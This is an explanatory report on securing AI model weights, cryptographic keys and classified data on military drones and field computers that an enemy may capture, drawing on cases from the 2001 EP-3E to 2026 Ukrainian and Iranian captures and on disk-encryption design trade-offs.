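# Protecting AI models and classified data on military devices that may be captured

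## What can an enemy gain from a captured device?

Armed forces now run AI models on computers inside drones, vehicles and field headquarters. Engineers call these computers edge devices because they work in the field, near the sensors that supply their data, rather than in a data center. According to Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments* (2026), the developer's intellectual property, the user's data and the authority to act on other systems move onto the device along with the model. An enemy who captures the device can gain all of these.

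Armies have lost radios and cipher machines to the enemy for a century and have routines for dealing with it. But many drones are now attritable, meaning cheap enough that their users accept losing them in combat, so capture has become ordinary. The devices now also carry trained models, which are much harder to replace than the codes in a lost radio.

### What a model consists of

A model is a long series of calculations. Given a camera image in the form of numbers, the computer multiplies and adds those numbers through many layers to produce a result, which might be a box around a vehicle with a score for how likely it is to be a tank. The arrangement of the layers, called the structure, is often public. The numbers the model multiplies by are called its weights, and they are mostly what makes a model that finds tanks different from one that finds fishing boats. *Securing the AI Lifecycle*,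 a guide from the American research organization RAND, calls the weights the "core intellectual property and operational logic" of an AI system.

Developers set the weights by training. They run an enormous number of examples through the model and adjust the weights slightly to reduce its errors. That takes a data center and, for a military model, labelled pictures of real equipment, which may be secret. Running the finished model on new data is called inference, and it needs far less computing. *Harnessing Edge AI to Strengthen National Security*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, presents this difference as the reason edge AI is possible, because developers can train a model once, at home, and then run it on a small processor.

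A device that runs a model by itself has to store the model's weights, because the processor cannot do inference without them. Anyone who copies the weights and knows the model's structure can run it too, without paying for the training. The owner still has the original and may never learn that a copy exists. A model with a billion weights at two bytes each takes up two gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory card.

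### Why the model travels with the device

Keeping the model in a guarded building and having the drone reach it by radio would avoid these risks, but the drone would lose its AI whenever the link failed. According to CSIS, both sides in Ukraine jam radio links, and Russian forces have also jammed GPS across whole areas. Miller and Lohn (2023) add in *Onboard AI* that when several devices share one mobile computing hub, they all lose their AI functions if the enemy destroys it. Radio traffic to the hub can also reveal a soldier's position. Bondar (2026), in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, attributes Russia's move to on-board autonomy to the same pressures. Ukrainian analysts who took apart Russia's V2U attack drone found none of the communication parts an operator would need to control it.

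Delay also matters, whether it comes from a weak processor or a bad link. Sodre, Barcelona and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Query and Temporal Reliability of Vision-Language Models as copilots*, tested three models that interpret images and text, using them as advisers to a simulated drone. The drone moved at 0.5 meters per second and could stray about 2.5 meters before it was beyond recovery, so an answer had to arrive within 5 seconds. On a desktop graphics card, a model with 11 billion weights answered in 3.3 seconds and completed every mission. On a laptop card with half the memory, the same model took 31 seconds and completed 31 percent. A model with 1.8 billion weights took 2.4 seconds on the laptop and completed 80 percent. An attack drone flies much faster than the simulated one, so it has much less time to wait for an answer.

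So the choice is between a small model on board, which keeps working under jamming, and a larger one reached over a link. Small models used to be much less accurate. Miller and Lohn compared the largest and smallest versions of YOLOv7, a family of object detectors, on a standard benchmark. The version small enough for a light drone scored 38.7 percent precision, against about 57 percent for the large one. Small models have improved a great deal since. In *OpenFlyV2*, Liu, You and colleagues (2026) put a model with one billion weights on a commercial quadcopter, where it followed instructions phrased like ordinary speech with no outside computing. It produced new flight directions ten times a second and reached its goal in 53 percent of 300 real flights. On tests of aerial image understanding, it matched or beat GPT-5.5, a far larger commercial model, in four tasks out of five. But the four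 rival navigation models that Liu and colleagues wanted to compare did not fit in the on-board computer's 16 gigabytes of memory. In *A Hierarchical Onboard Vision-Language-Navigation Framework for Aerial Robots in Complex Environments*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had to speed up their own model seven- to ninefold for the same class of hardware.

*General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments*, from the AI governance research institute GovAI, estimates that models as capable as today's best won't fit on most drones for at least one to three years. It predicts that militaries will mix the two arrangements until then.

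If capture were the only concern, a remote model would be the clear choice, because the drone would hold no weights, only the credentials for reaching them. RAND accordingly advises storing weights on secure servers rather than local devices. That advice is practical for an office but not for a drone that must work through jamming. GovAI also thinks the leading American developers may refuse to let their models run in combat zones for fear of weight theft. US forces would then be left with open-weight models, which anyone can download, and the best of those are Chinese. If GovAI is right, the risk of capture affects which models soldiers can use well before any device is lost.

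### What the device holds

A cryptographic key is a long random number that controls how data is scrambled. Symmetric encryption uses the same key to scramble and unscramble data, so every radio on a shared network holds the same secret key. Public-key encryption uses a matched pair of keys. Anyone may have the public key, which scrambles messages or checks signatures, but only the owner holds the private key, which unscrambles messages or signs them. An enemy gains nothing from a captured public key but can use a captured private key to pose as the device.

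The US government classifies information by how much its disclosure could harm national security. Disclosing Confidential information could cause damage, Secret information serious damage, and Top Secret information exceptionally grave damage. Controlled unclassified information falls below these levels, but agencies must still restrict it. A computer generally takes the level of the most sensitive information on it.

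No single device carries everything in the table below. A cheap attack drone may have only the first few items, while a command post may have them all. The times are order-of-magnitude estimates.

| What is on the device | Who could use it, and for what | How fast its value fades |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model weights | Weapons laboratories: run the model, try out camouflage and decoys against it, copy it into their own systems | Months to years, until the owner fields a different model |
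| Software that runs the model | Engineers: learn how sure the model must be before the device acts, what it does when it loses its signal, and where the code has flaws | Months, until a substantial update |
| Cryptographic keys | Signals intelligence units: read radio traffic, send false messages | Minutes to days for new traffic; much longer for traffic the enemy has already recorded |
| Network credentials | Cyber units: log in as the device and look for a way further in | Until the owner notices the loss and cancels them |
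| Maps, routes and target lists | The nearest enemy commander: move what is on the list, find the launch site, set an ambush | Hours to days; longer for bridges and buildings |
| Recorded sensor data | Intelligence analysts: see what the device saw, including its own side's positions, and judge how good its sensors are | Days for positions, years for sensor quality |
| Document stores in a command post | Intelligence services: plans, orders, names, sources | Days for a plan, years for a name |
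| Language model in a command post | Intelligence services: question it about the documents it can reach, read its stored conversations | As long as the documents; its weights last as other weights do |

The value of captured weights depends a lot on where they came from. RAND lists three consequences of theft or tampering: replication of the model, worse performance and targeted attacks. Replication is mostly useless to an enemy if the model was already public. Bondar reports that Russian developers build on Llama and Mistral from the West and on Qwen and DeepSeek from China. An enemy who captures an adapted version of one of these models could have downloaded the original, and gains only the adaptation. That may still be the valuable part, since it can show which objects the developers trained the model to find.

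The Pentagon has made deals with seven technology companies to put language models on its classified networks, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Navy signs deal with AI firm for training underwater drones*. A staff officer can use such a model to get an answer from thousands of files without reading them. An enemy who captures a device with a session still open could do the same, and would learn from the log of earlier questions what the staff was worried about.

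### Replacing a key and replacing a model

Losing a key has very different consequences from losing a model's weights, although both are numbers in a file. The owner can replace a lost key, because any other random number of the same length works equally well. Random numbers would not work in place of the weights, which are the product of training.

When a unit reports a radio lost, its key managers cancel the old keys and distribute new ones to the other users. How fast the new keys arrive depends on the delivery method. *The keys to protecting the Army's firepower* (Bailey, 2024) describes the traditional method, where soldiers carried the Army's keys by hand on portable loaders, sometimes across a combat zone, and a newer one, where software sends them over the network. After a typhoon in August 2023 cut off a signal battalion in Japan from its usual supply of keys, a center in Okinawa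 sent it keys over the network, and its secure communications kept running.

Replacing keys over a network can take minutes or hours. It can also go wrong, and the public evidence of this comes mostly from emergency radios, which use similar methods. CISA (2023), the US civilian cybersecurity agency, warns that one lost radio can compromise an entire radio system. The Project 25 Technology Interest Group (2025), an industry body for such radios, says that where technicians load keys by hand, one compromised radio means rekeying the fleet. The Iowa Department of Public Safety cautions that changing keys can take a lot of time, labor and money, and notes in its guidance on over-the-air rekeying that a radio switched off when the new keys go out may miss them. New keys also don't protect messages the enemy recorded earlier and can now read. An older U.S. Air Force instruction for key managers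 therefore requires both an "emergency supersession" of the keys after a compromise and a review of the traffic sent while the compromised keys were in use.

Replacing a model is an engineering project. *Latent AI — AMMO*, a catalog entry from the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, lists the steps: monitor the model in the field, get data back from the devices, retrain, compile the result for each type of hardware, validate it and send it out again. Taylor (2024), in *DoD using AI, machine learning to speed up improvements to uncrewed vehicles*, reports that for the Navy's Lionfish underwater drone this once meant pulling the software out of the vehicle and mailing it to engineers, who sent it back six months later. In an exercise in the fall of 2023, the Navy cut the time for a model update from six months to a few days, according to Defense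 Daily's *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced Retraining Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs*. In 2026 it signed a $99.7 million contract for the same purpose, this time with Iranian mines in the Strait of Hormuz in mind. The contractor's chief executive told Tom's Hardware that drones trained on Russian mines could be ready for Iranian ones "in a week rather than a year".

The Navy achieved these impressive gains on a somewhat different task, teaching a model to recognize new objects. After a capture, the owner needs a model that makes different mistakes from the old one, and more training on much the same data may not produce one. The new weights must then reach every device that shares the model, often over poor links. A billion-weight model takes up two gigabytes, about sixty million times as much data to send as a 256-bit key, which is 32 bytes.

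### The state of the device and the captor

How much of the inventory an enemy gets depends on the condition of the device and who is holding it. Three conditions matter.

A device that is *switched off* loses the contents of its working memory but keeps what is in storage. The captor can read everything in storage unless the owner encrypted it. Ukrainian investigators read the unencrypted storage of a Russian attack drone's computer, according to DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026).

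A device that is *running but locked* rejects commands from strangers, but it is still using its own data, so it holds its storage keys, and probably the model weights, in usable form. A drone that comes down with its battery intact is often in this state. It has no screen or password prompt, so "locked" means only that its ports and radio reject anyone who cannot prove their identity.

A device that is *running and unlocked* lets the captor see and do whatever its user could. The typical case is a laptop in a command post whose staff left in a hurry.

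What an enemy can gain depends on the captor's time and tools. A soldier in the field has minutes and little or no equipment. He can read an unlocked screen, take a memory card and pass the device to the rear. A field exploitation team has hours or days, along with computers, cables and forensic software, and can copy any unencrypted storage. A state laboratory has months. Its specialists can open the chips and measure their power use, and if the enemy has captured twenty drones of one type, they can ruin several while learning how to attack the rest.

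The best-equipped captor does not always learn the most. A soldier at an unlocked command-post laptop may learn more in ten minutes than a laboratory learns in six months from a switched-off drone with well-encrypted storage. Most of what the laboratory might find also loses value with time. If it needs five months to get into the drone, the keys will probably have been out of use since the first week and useful only for decrypting old recordings, and the target list will be for a battle that is over. The model weights may still be valuable, because every other drone of that type may still be running them.

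## What have captors recovered from lost equipment?

Owners seldom publish what an enemy recovered from their equipment, and captors choose what to show. The most complete public account of a loss is 25 years old and came out only through a leak. It concerns a plane that carried no AI but did carry cryptographic keys and specialized software. Its owners were far better prepared to lose the keys than the software.

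### The EP-3E on Hainan, 2001

On April 1, 2001, a Chinese fighter collided over the South China Sea with a US Navy EP-3E, a propeller plane that intercepts radio and radar signals. The pilot landed the damaged EP-3E at a Chinese air base on Hainan island. China held the 24 crew members for 11 days and later returned the plane in pieces. The Navy and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, set up a team to estimate the intelligence damage. The team questioned the crew twice, examined the returned plane and re-enacted the crew's attempts to destroy equipment. The Intercept published the team's secret report, which Edward Snowden had obtained, as *10th Anniversary Edition EP-3 Damage Assessment* (2017).

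The crew had about 40 minutes between the collision and the landing, and only about 20 once the pilot had decided where to land. Only one crew member had ever taken part in an in-flight destruction drill, according to The Intercept's *Burn After Reading*, which includes interviews with two of the crew. They had no shredder, so they tore up paper by hand and stretched tapes until they snapped. The one ax aboard was blunt. They stamped on laptops and bent them over a chair, which wrecks a laptop but can leave its hard drive readable. They broke the screens and controls of the interception equipment but not the tuners and signal processors, which were the most critical parts.

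Throwing things out of the plane worked much better. The crew threw most of the cryptographic keys out of the emergency hatch, along with codebooks and two laptops. They also cleared the memory of the encryption devices they had to leave behind. The investigators concluded that the crew had enough time to throw out everything sensitive, but 16 keys stayed aboard, along with other codebooks, more laptops and a large signal-processing computer. One crew member smashed equipment with a heavy metal case, probably the one that held keys, until the case burst open and scattered its secret contents around the cabin.

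The investigators still rated the damage to American cryptography as low, and they credited the design of the cipher machines. Designers of US machines assume that an enemy will capture one, so the secrecy of a message depends on the key, which normally changes every day. Within 15 hours of the landing, key managers had replaced every key except one, a worldwide GPS key with 250,000 users. They had to notify all those users first, which took nearly two weeks. The plane also carried almost a month's worth of keys for dates after the flight, which nobody aboard needed. The investigators worried less about China reading messages than about China studying how the Americans made their keys and then building better ciphers of its own.

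The interception software was a more serious loss. The two most sensitive computers held tools for collecting and analyzing signals, and the investigators counted everything on them as compromised. One computer had detailed instructions for processing more than two dozen kinds of traffic between command centers, radars, missile batteries and aircraft. China could also have learned which of its signals the United States was collecting, and that the United States could locate Chinese submarines by their transmissions. The crew had overlooked a tape with 45 minutes of Chinese naval communications in both encrypted and decrypted form. The investigators rated the damage to tactical interception as medium, meaning it was significant and would take a concerted effort to repair.

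The plan was for the crew to destroy this material before it could be captured, and nobody had designed it to stay secure if they failed. The investigators pointed out that destruction methods had not kept up with an era in which "capabilities reside in software, not hardware". They wanted the Navy to assume that interception systems would be lost and make them useless to a captor, as it already did with ciphers, and they named laptop encryption as a promising method. A model on a captured drone poses much the same problem as the interception software did, because its owner can't replace it as quickly as a cryptographic key.

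The investigators called material compromised if China could have read it, but they did not know whether China had. The crew had kept no full inventory of the classified material aboard, so the list of losses depended on memory. As of July 2001, the NSA had seen no change in Chinese communications that would suggest China had benefited. The journalist Seymour Hersh wrote in 2010 that the NSA had later picked up signs of China reading US naval messages, but The Intercept points out that he did not explain why anyone connected those signs to the plane.

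In January 1968 North Korea captured the USS Pueblo, an American intelligence ship, with cipher machines aboard. Without current keys, the machines should have been of little use. But John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist, had recently begun selling keys to the Soviet Union. Historians generally think the Soviets combined his keys with what they learned from the Pueblo to read American naval traffic. So an owner who judges a loss only by what was on the device may overlook what the enemy already has.

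### The MQ-9 in the Black Sea, 2023

A drone has no crew to smash equipment or throw it out, so its operators have to erase its secrets by radio or program the drone to erase them itself. On March 14, 2023, a Russian fighter struck the propeller of an American MQ-9 Reaper, a large surveillance and attack drone, over the Black Sea, and the operators brought the drone down in the water. Two US officials told CNN that the United States had remotely wiped its sensitive software before Russia could collect the drone. General Mark Milley, then the most senior US military officer, estimated that the wreck lay under 4,000 to 5,000 feet of water and was confident that nothing of value remained.

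Russia said it would try to recover the drone. American officials later told reporters that the Russians had picked up small pieces of debris.

All the evidence that the wipe succeeded comes from the drone's owner. The officials did not explain what the operators had erased or how they had confirmed it, and no outsider has examined the drone's storage. The deep water may have protected the secrets as effectively as the wipe did. The incident is a weak test of remote erasure, but it shows that the US military had a way to attempt it on a drone already in service.

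### Iran's captures: the RQ-170 and the Dive-LD

Iran has taken two American drones that looked almost undamaged. The first was an RQ-170 Sentinel, a stealth reconnaissance aircraft, which Iran took in December 2011 and showed on television. President Obama publicly asked for it back (Stone and Jeans, 2026, *Iran likely to reverse-engineer captured US underwater drone*), so nobody disputes that Iran had it.

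Iranian officials said that an electronic warfare unit had taken control of the drone and landed it. American officials said that it had malfunctioned. Neither side has published evidence that would settle how Iran got the drone.

Iran also said that it had reverse-engineered the drone, and that claim is partly true. It later unveiled drones of its own that, in Stone and Jeans's words, "appeared to draw heavily on" the RQ-170's design. In February 2018 an Israeli helicopter shot down one of these after it flew in from Syria, and Israeli officers who had the wreckage described it as a copy of the RQ-170. This is good evidence that Iran copied the shape, but no evidence that it copied the stealth coating, sensors or software, which are all harder to reproduce.

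Iranian commanders said in 2012 that they had extracted the data from the drone's memory, and they gave details of its earlier flights and maintenance. In February 2013 Iranian television broadcast aerial video that it said came from the drone. If the video was genuine, Iran had read at least some of the stored sensor recordings. The United States did not confirm it, and Iran could have learned some of the flight and maintenance details elsewhere. Iran did have the airframe and plausibly recovered recordings, but only its own statements support its claim to have extracted everything.

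The second capture was of a Dive-LD, a three-ton underwater drone made by the American company Anduril that can work on its own for up to ten days. Iran's Revolutionary Guards published photographs of it on September 8, 2026, and said that their navy had intercepted it at the entrance to the Strait of Hormuz. *U.S. military's Anduril Dive-LD drone was 'dead in the water'* (Vincent, 2026) reports the American account, which is that the drone broke down and then drifted for more than a day before Iran announced the capture. The two countries disagreed in almost the same way in 2011. Naval Today's *Iran captured a Dive-LD* (2026) cautions that nobody has independently established what happened.

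Captain Tim Hawkins of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, told Vincent that the drone was an older model, had gathered no sensitive data and had no classified sonar or radar aboard. But he also told Vincent it had been "surveying regional waters in support of ongoing operations", so it had presumably collected some data, even if Central Command did not consider the data sensitive. A survey route alone could show Iran where the Americans were looking. Anduril delivered its first Dive-LD to the Navy only in April 2025, so an "older model" could still be close to what the Navy uses now.

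Hawkins's statement covers data, sonar and radar, but not model weights, keys or the autonomy software that lets the drone steer itself and carry out its mission without an operator. The part of Anduril's comment relayed in Sputnik's *Iran Seizes $1M+ Advanced US Navy Underwater Drone in Hormuz* (2026) doesn't cover these either. In it, a company spokesperson said that the Dive-LD was made for places where its loss was "an expected possibility", and that it had already worked for thousands of hours. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, but the quotation originated with the American site TWZ. Trevithick's TWZ article, *Everything We Know About The U.S. Navy's Submersible Drone Iran Just Captured* (2026), also notes that the system was meant to be risked in contested waters, but a company can expect to lose a drone without having made its software unreadable.

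The only person to address the software was an outsider, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank. He told Stone and Jeans that the software had built-in defenses, and that Iran could "definitely reverse-engineer the mechanical systems". Clark did not describe the defenses. They might include encryption, automatic erasure or protected chips, which differ greatly in what they can withstand.

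The drone's condition would help answer the question. Iran's embassy in Ghana joked on social media that it was "still blinking" when the Guards picked it up. If that was literally true, the drone had power, and any keys in its working memory may have survived until the Iranians reached it. But the embassy was mocking the Americans, so its post is poor evidence that the drone still had power.

Iran has since made larger claims. Press TV, the Iranian state broadcaster, said in *Prize catch beneath the waves* (2026) that the capture could expose navigation data and intelligence about the seabed. Another Iranian embassy promised an "unboxing ceremony" for the next morning, but almost two weeks later a spokesman for the Guards was still saying that reverse engineering would begin, according to Press TV's *Iran to begin reverse-engineering captured US underwater drone* (2026). Later that month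 the Guards claimed to have captured a second American underwater vehicle, a Remus 600, in an intelligence and electronic warfare operation, according to Press TV's *IRGC captures second US underwater drone in Strait of Hormuz* (2026). Press TV's *Iran reverse-engineering captured US military equipment* (2026) reports that in November an adviser to the Guards said Iranian experts were working on equipment captured during the 40-day war. Iran may well be doing all of this, but starting to take a drone apart is far from reading its software.

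### The Molniya in Zaporizhzhia, 2026

The best public evidence of a captor examining a captured AI weapon comes from Ukraine. On July 6, 2026, a Russian Molniya, a cheap mass-produced attack drone, struck at a gas station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. On August 24, The New York Times reported that Ukrainian investigators believed the drone had chosen its own final target. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), an independent Russian news outlet's account of that report, gives their reasons. The drones had cameras but no antennas for an operator, and none of the half-dozen or so in the group was transmitting. Investigators also found an Nvidia Jetson Orin inside, a small computer for running AI models that costs a few hundred dollars.

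Ukrainian military intelligence keeps a public catalog of parts from Russian weapons, and according to DroneXL, investigators had already found the same Nvidia module in three other types of Russian weapon. They could tell from the parts that Russia might be using AI, but they needed to read the storage to find out what the AI did.

The captors could read the data on this drone because Russia had not encrypted it. Ukrainian officials said they viewed the terrain images that the drone used to stay on course. A drone can navigate without GPS by comparing such images with what its camera sees, so the stored images can show a captor which ground the drone was prepared to cross. The experts also examined the code and said it showed what kinds of target the drone was trained to recognize, including propane tanks, according to DroneXL. Defenders who know this could cover the tanks or put decoys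 near them, although nobody has reported that Ukraine did so.

Ukraine probably could have taken the model's weights, but there is no public confirmation that it did. The weights were very probably on the drone, because it had no link to a remote model and had to carry its own, and Russia had left the storage open. But neither Meduza nor DroneXL reports that Ukraine recovered them, and neither cites an official who claims to have copied the weights, run the model or tested camouflage against it. A programmer can often learn what a drone is looking for without the weights, because the targeting code is usually in a separate file and often includes a plain list of the categories the model can detect.

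It is also unclear which drone the files came from. Meduza attributes the unencrypted computer to the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia, but officials told the Times that some of the AI-equipped drones had failed to explode and stayed mostly intact. They showed the reporters the wreckage of two of these, with the Nvidia module still inside. The drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article. This uncertainty would matter in a criminal trial, but it matters much less for what a captor can recover, because the drones were of the same type.

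An attack drone's warhead should destroy its computer along with the target, which may be why Russia did not use encryption. But if the warhead fails to explode, the enemy can recover the computer intact. Russia was also still experimenting. Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands the city's air defenses, told the Times that the Russians were looking for the system's mistakes to fix them. If they retrain the model often, what Ukraine learned in July may already be out of date.

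The story relies on Ukrainian officials, who had reasons to publicize both an American chip in a Russian weapon and a machine that killed civilians on its own. But their claim is specific, and anyone with a cable and some experience can read the unencrypted storage of a small computer, so there is little reason to doubt that they read it.

### Biometric devices and overrun headquarters

An enemy that overruns a base may capture hundreds of devices in a day, whereas aircraft and drones are usually lost one at a time. When the Taliban took over Afghanistan in August 2021, they seized American handheld devices that identify people by their fingerprints, irises and faces, The Intercept reported that month. US forces had used the devices to look for insurgents and to check Afghans who worked for the US. Those Afghans would be in danger if the Taliban obtained a list of them.

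Nobody has published an examination of the devices the Taliban took, but the Chaos Computer Club, a German association of hackers, has examined similar ones. In 2022 its researchers bought six used American biometric devices on eBay. These had not come from the Taliban, but they were of the same kinds that US forces had used in Afghanistan. Their storage was unencrypted, and a well-known default password opened them. One of them, last used in Afghanistan in 2012, held names, photographs, fingerprints and iris scans of 2,632 people. If the abandoned devices were set up the same way, a Taliban technician could have read them easily.

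It is harder to establish whether the Taliban used the data against anyone. A former Afghan commander told Human Rights Watch that his Taliban captors had scanned his fingerprints and irises. But such scans could have been checked against the fallen government's own identity databases, which covered far more people than a handheld device. The ten-year-old records on eBay are still worrying because an army can replace its keys, and eventually its models, but not an Afghan interpreter's fingerprints.

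The public record is thinner still for headquarters captured with their computers. The best-documented case is an unusual one, the house in Abbottabad, Pakistan, where American commandos killed Osama bin Laden in May 2011. They were on the ground for about 40 minutes and carried off computers, drives and memory cards. In November 2017 the CIA released nearly 470,000 more files from the raid, including some 18,000 documents and bin Laden's journal. The commandos could take all of this without understanding it on the spot.

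Cases from recent wars mostly involve paper. When Russian troops fled Balakliia, in eastern Ukraine, in September 2022, they left behind a command bunker full of documents. Reuters reporters reviewed more than a thousand pages, which included records of losses and messages to superiors in Moscow. Ukraine's security service has also described Russian attempts to get into Ukrainian military networks through captured tablets. Russia and Ukraine have surely captured many of each other's laptops, but neither army has published an inventory of what it found on the computers in an overrun headquarters.

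On October 7, 2023, Hamas fighters overran several Israeli bases, including the headquarters of the division responsible for Gaza. The New York Times described video from a camera worn by one of the attackers, who was later killed. In it, gunmen enter a room full of computers at an Israeli intelligence site and kill two soldiers hiding there. The Times did not report that the group took any data, and Israel has said little publicly about what data may have been taken from its computers.

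### How far to trust each side

Owners' public statements probably understate a loss, and captors' statements probably overstate the gain. An owner wants to reassure allies and avoid telling the enemy what to look for, so the United States tends to describe a lost machine as old, broken or already wiped. A captor wants to embarrass the owner, so Iran announces successes too soon for its engineers to have achieved them.

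An owner's account of lost equipment can depend heavily on its audience. US officials refused for more than a decade to say publicly what China might have learned from the EP-3E. In secret, US investigators had assumed the worst about nearly everything left aboard, because the NSA needed to know which of its methods might stop working.

Captors also have a reason to keep what they learn secret. If China had learned from the EP-3E how to hide its submarines' transmissions, announcing it would only have prompted the Americans to look for another method. Someone who has copied a drone's weights and found camouflage that defeats the model gains most if the owner keeps using the same model. Neither side in any of the cases below has publicly confirmed that a captor copied an AI model and ran it, but that would also be true if a captor had done so and kept it secret.

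| Loss | What the owner destroyed or erased | What the captor got | Basis for believing it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EP-3E plane, China, 2001 | Most keys; memory of the encryption devices; some laptops and screens | 16 keys, interception software, technical data, a tape of decrypted messages | The owner's secret investigation, later leaked; it counted what China could have read |
| RQ-170 drone, Iran, 2011 | Nothing announced | A nearly whole aircraft, whose shape Iran copied; perhaps recorded video | Both sides confirm the capture and Israel recovered a copy; only Iran vouches for the video |
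| Bin Laden's house, Pakistan, 2011 | Nothing known | Hundreds of thousands of files | The captor published them |
| Biometric devices, Afghanistan, 2021 | Not known | The devices, and probably readable personal records | Press reports of the seizure; researchers read similar devices bought online |
| Command bunker, Balakliia, 2022 | Not known | Paper records; nothing public about computers | Reporters read the papers |
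| MQ-9 drone, Black Sea, 2023 | Sensitive software, by remote command | Small pieces of debris | The owner's officials only |
| Israeli bases, 2023 | Not known | Access to rooms with computers; nothing public about data | An attacker's video, described by reporters |
| Molniya drones, Ukraine, 2026 | Nothing, where the warhead failed | Terrain images and targeting code; probably the weights, but without confirmation | The captor's officials, through The New York Times |
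| Dive-LD drone, Iran, 2026 | Nothing announced | An apparently whole vehicle; what Iran read from its storage is unknown | Both sides confirm the capture and disagree about its value |

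## How does encrypted storage protect a captured device, and when does it fail?

Russia could have kept Ukrainian investigators from directly reading the Molniya drone's storage by encrypting the whole disk with free software from the computer's maker. But a drone has to start up without anyone typing a password, so it usually carries the means of unlocking its disk, and an enemy who captures the drone gets both.

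### The keys that lock a disk

Disk encryption uses at least two keys. When the owner sets up the disk, the software generates a random number, called the data key, and encrypts everything on the disk with it. The software decrypts each piece of data when a program asks for it, so the AI model runs as it would from an ordinary disk. The data key is stored on the same disk, but the software first encrypts, or "wraps", it with a second key. The second key comes from outside the disk, either from a chip on the circuit board or from a person with a password or a plug-in token. Without it, everything on the disk, including the wrapped data key, looks like random numbers to a captor.

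The extra key lets an owner change the password just by wrapping the data key again, which takes a fraction of a second. Changing the data key itself would mean rewriting the whole disk.

A 256-bit key is one of 2^256 possible numbers, or about 10^77. A captor with a billion computers, each trying a trillion keys a second, would on average have to try half of the possible keys, which would take about 2 × 10^48 years. The universe is about 1.4 × 10^10 years old. Even a 128-bit key would take around five billion years.

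Encryption on a 20-megabyte object detector is no easier to break than encryption on a 100-gigabyte language model. AES, the standard cipher for disks, works on blocks of 16 bytes, and the same key encrypts every block of the model. A captor can therefore check a guess at the key against a single block with predictable contents, such as the start of a file, however large the model is.

The second key is usually easier to attack. If the software derives it from a six-digit PIN, a computer that tries a thousand PINs a second can try all million in about 17 minutes. Good designs therefore mix the PIN with a long secret stored inside a chip, so the captor can't guess PINs on other computers, and the chip locks after a few wrong tries.

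### Starting up with nobody aboard

A drone may have to restart in the air after a voltage drop or a software crash, with nobody there to type in a password as a staff officer would on a laptop. Designers have several ways to get the key into the drone, but each involves a trade-off.

One way is to keep the second key in a chip and let the drone unlock its own disk. This would add little protection without secure boot, a start-up process in which the device checks each program's signature before running it. The manufacturer builds the first code to run into the processor, where nobody can change it. That code checks the signature on the next program, using a public key whose fingerprint the drone's builder has permanently burned into the chip. That program checks the one after it, and so on up to the operating system. The chip is meant to release the disk key only to software that has passed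 these checks. A captor who moves the disk to his own computer can't read it, and if he replaces the drone's operating system with his own, the drone won't start.

A captor can still switch the drone on. It then runs its genuine software, which unlocks the disk, but the device itself stays locked. To get further, the captor needs a flaw in the software, an open port or a way to read the memory.

Alternatively, the ground crew can load the key at launch into volatile memory, which loses its contents without power. This protects the data very well once the drone's battery is dead, because nothing left on board can unlock the disk. But a power failure in flight, such as one caused by a loose connector, also erases the key and locks the drone out of its own disk. A small backup battery for the key memory would preserve the key through a short power cut, but it would also preserve it if the drone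 were captured.

The drone could also request its key by radio each time it starts, which lets the owner withhold the key from a drone that has gone missing. But the captor also has the credentials the drone uses to prove its identity, so someone has to notice the loss before the request arrives. Jamming can also prevent a drone that is still flying from receiving its key, which defeats much of the purpose of putting the model on board.

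Finally, the owner can split the key between the device and its operator. The usual method makes two random-looking numbers that give the key when combined but reveal nothing about it separately. This works well for a vehicle or a command-post computer, where the crew can supply its share again after a restart. For a drone, the operator has to load their share at launch or send it by radio.

| Where the key comes from | What a captor has if the drone is off | What the drone loses if power fails in flight |
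| --- | --- | --- |
| A chip, after secure boot | A drone that unlocks its own disk when he switches it on | The time it takes to restart |
| The ground crew, into volatile memory | An encrypted disk | Its model, for the rest of the flight |
| The owner, over a link | An encrypted disk, and credentials that work until the owner cancels them | Its model, until it can reach the owner again |
| Device and operator, half each | An encrypted disk and one useless share | Its model, until the operator supplies the other share again |

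A designer can encrypt different parts of the disk with different keys. The flight software could use a key held in the chip, and the targeting model could use a key loaded at launch. A drone that restarted in the air could then still fly home.

Recordings can get better protection than either, because the drone doesn't need to read them back. It can encrypt each recording with a fresh key, encrypt that key with its home base's public key, and delete the unencrypted copy of the key. Only the base has the private key, so even a captor with full control of the running drone can't open earlier recordings. This method can't protect the weights, because the processor has to read them while the model runs.

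### What US forces use

A Defense Department checklist, reproduced in STIG Viewer's *Controlled Unclassified Information* (2026), requires units to encrypt all non-public unclassified data on mobile devices and removable media using commercially available technology. For classified data, the NSA offers two main options.

The older route is to buy an encryptor that the NSA has examined and certified. Units must track most of these devices individually through a special accounting system, which is awkward for equipment they expect to lose. The Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS), which writes the security rules for the government's classified networks, therefore created a category with lighter rules, defined in its *Cryptographic High Value Products* (2012). Despite the name, losing one of these encryptors does less harm than losing other certified models. They contain only unclassified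 parts and algorithms, and they can protect information up to Secret. When no key is loaded, a unit may handle one much as it would an expensive radio.

The rules are much stricter once the encryptor has a key in it. The unit must then protect the encryptor at the same level as the key and notify the NSA if the encryptor is lost. CNSS still counts a device with keys inside as "unkeyed" if the item that activates them, such as a PIN or a removable ignition key, is absent. Units must ship that item separately from the device.

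A drone that can start by itself doesn't fit this scheme well because it always carries whatever activates its keys. By the CNSS definition it is always keyed, so every loss is the serious kind. A drone that loses its keys when it loses power would become unkeyed when its battery died.

General Dynamics Mission Systems' *TACLANE-C175N CHVP Encryptor* (2022) advertises one of these products for unmanned operations and tactical units that may have to leave equipment behind. It encrypts voice and data sent over a network, so it would not protect model weights stored on a drone's disk. Stored data needs a separate encryptor, and the same company sells an NSA-certified one.

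The newer route is Commercial Solutions for Classified, a program that lets agencies protect classified data with commercial products if they combine them in two independent layers. If one product has a flaw, the other should still protect the data. NSA's *Capability Packages* lists the designs, which do not prescribe particular products and each come with a classified assessment of the remaining risk. The storage package, dated March 2026, adds a design with two layers of software disk encryption and expands the options for restricting access by location. A tactical package, approved in July 2024, covers portable battlefield networks.

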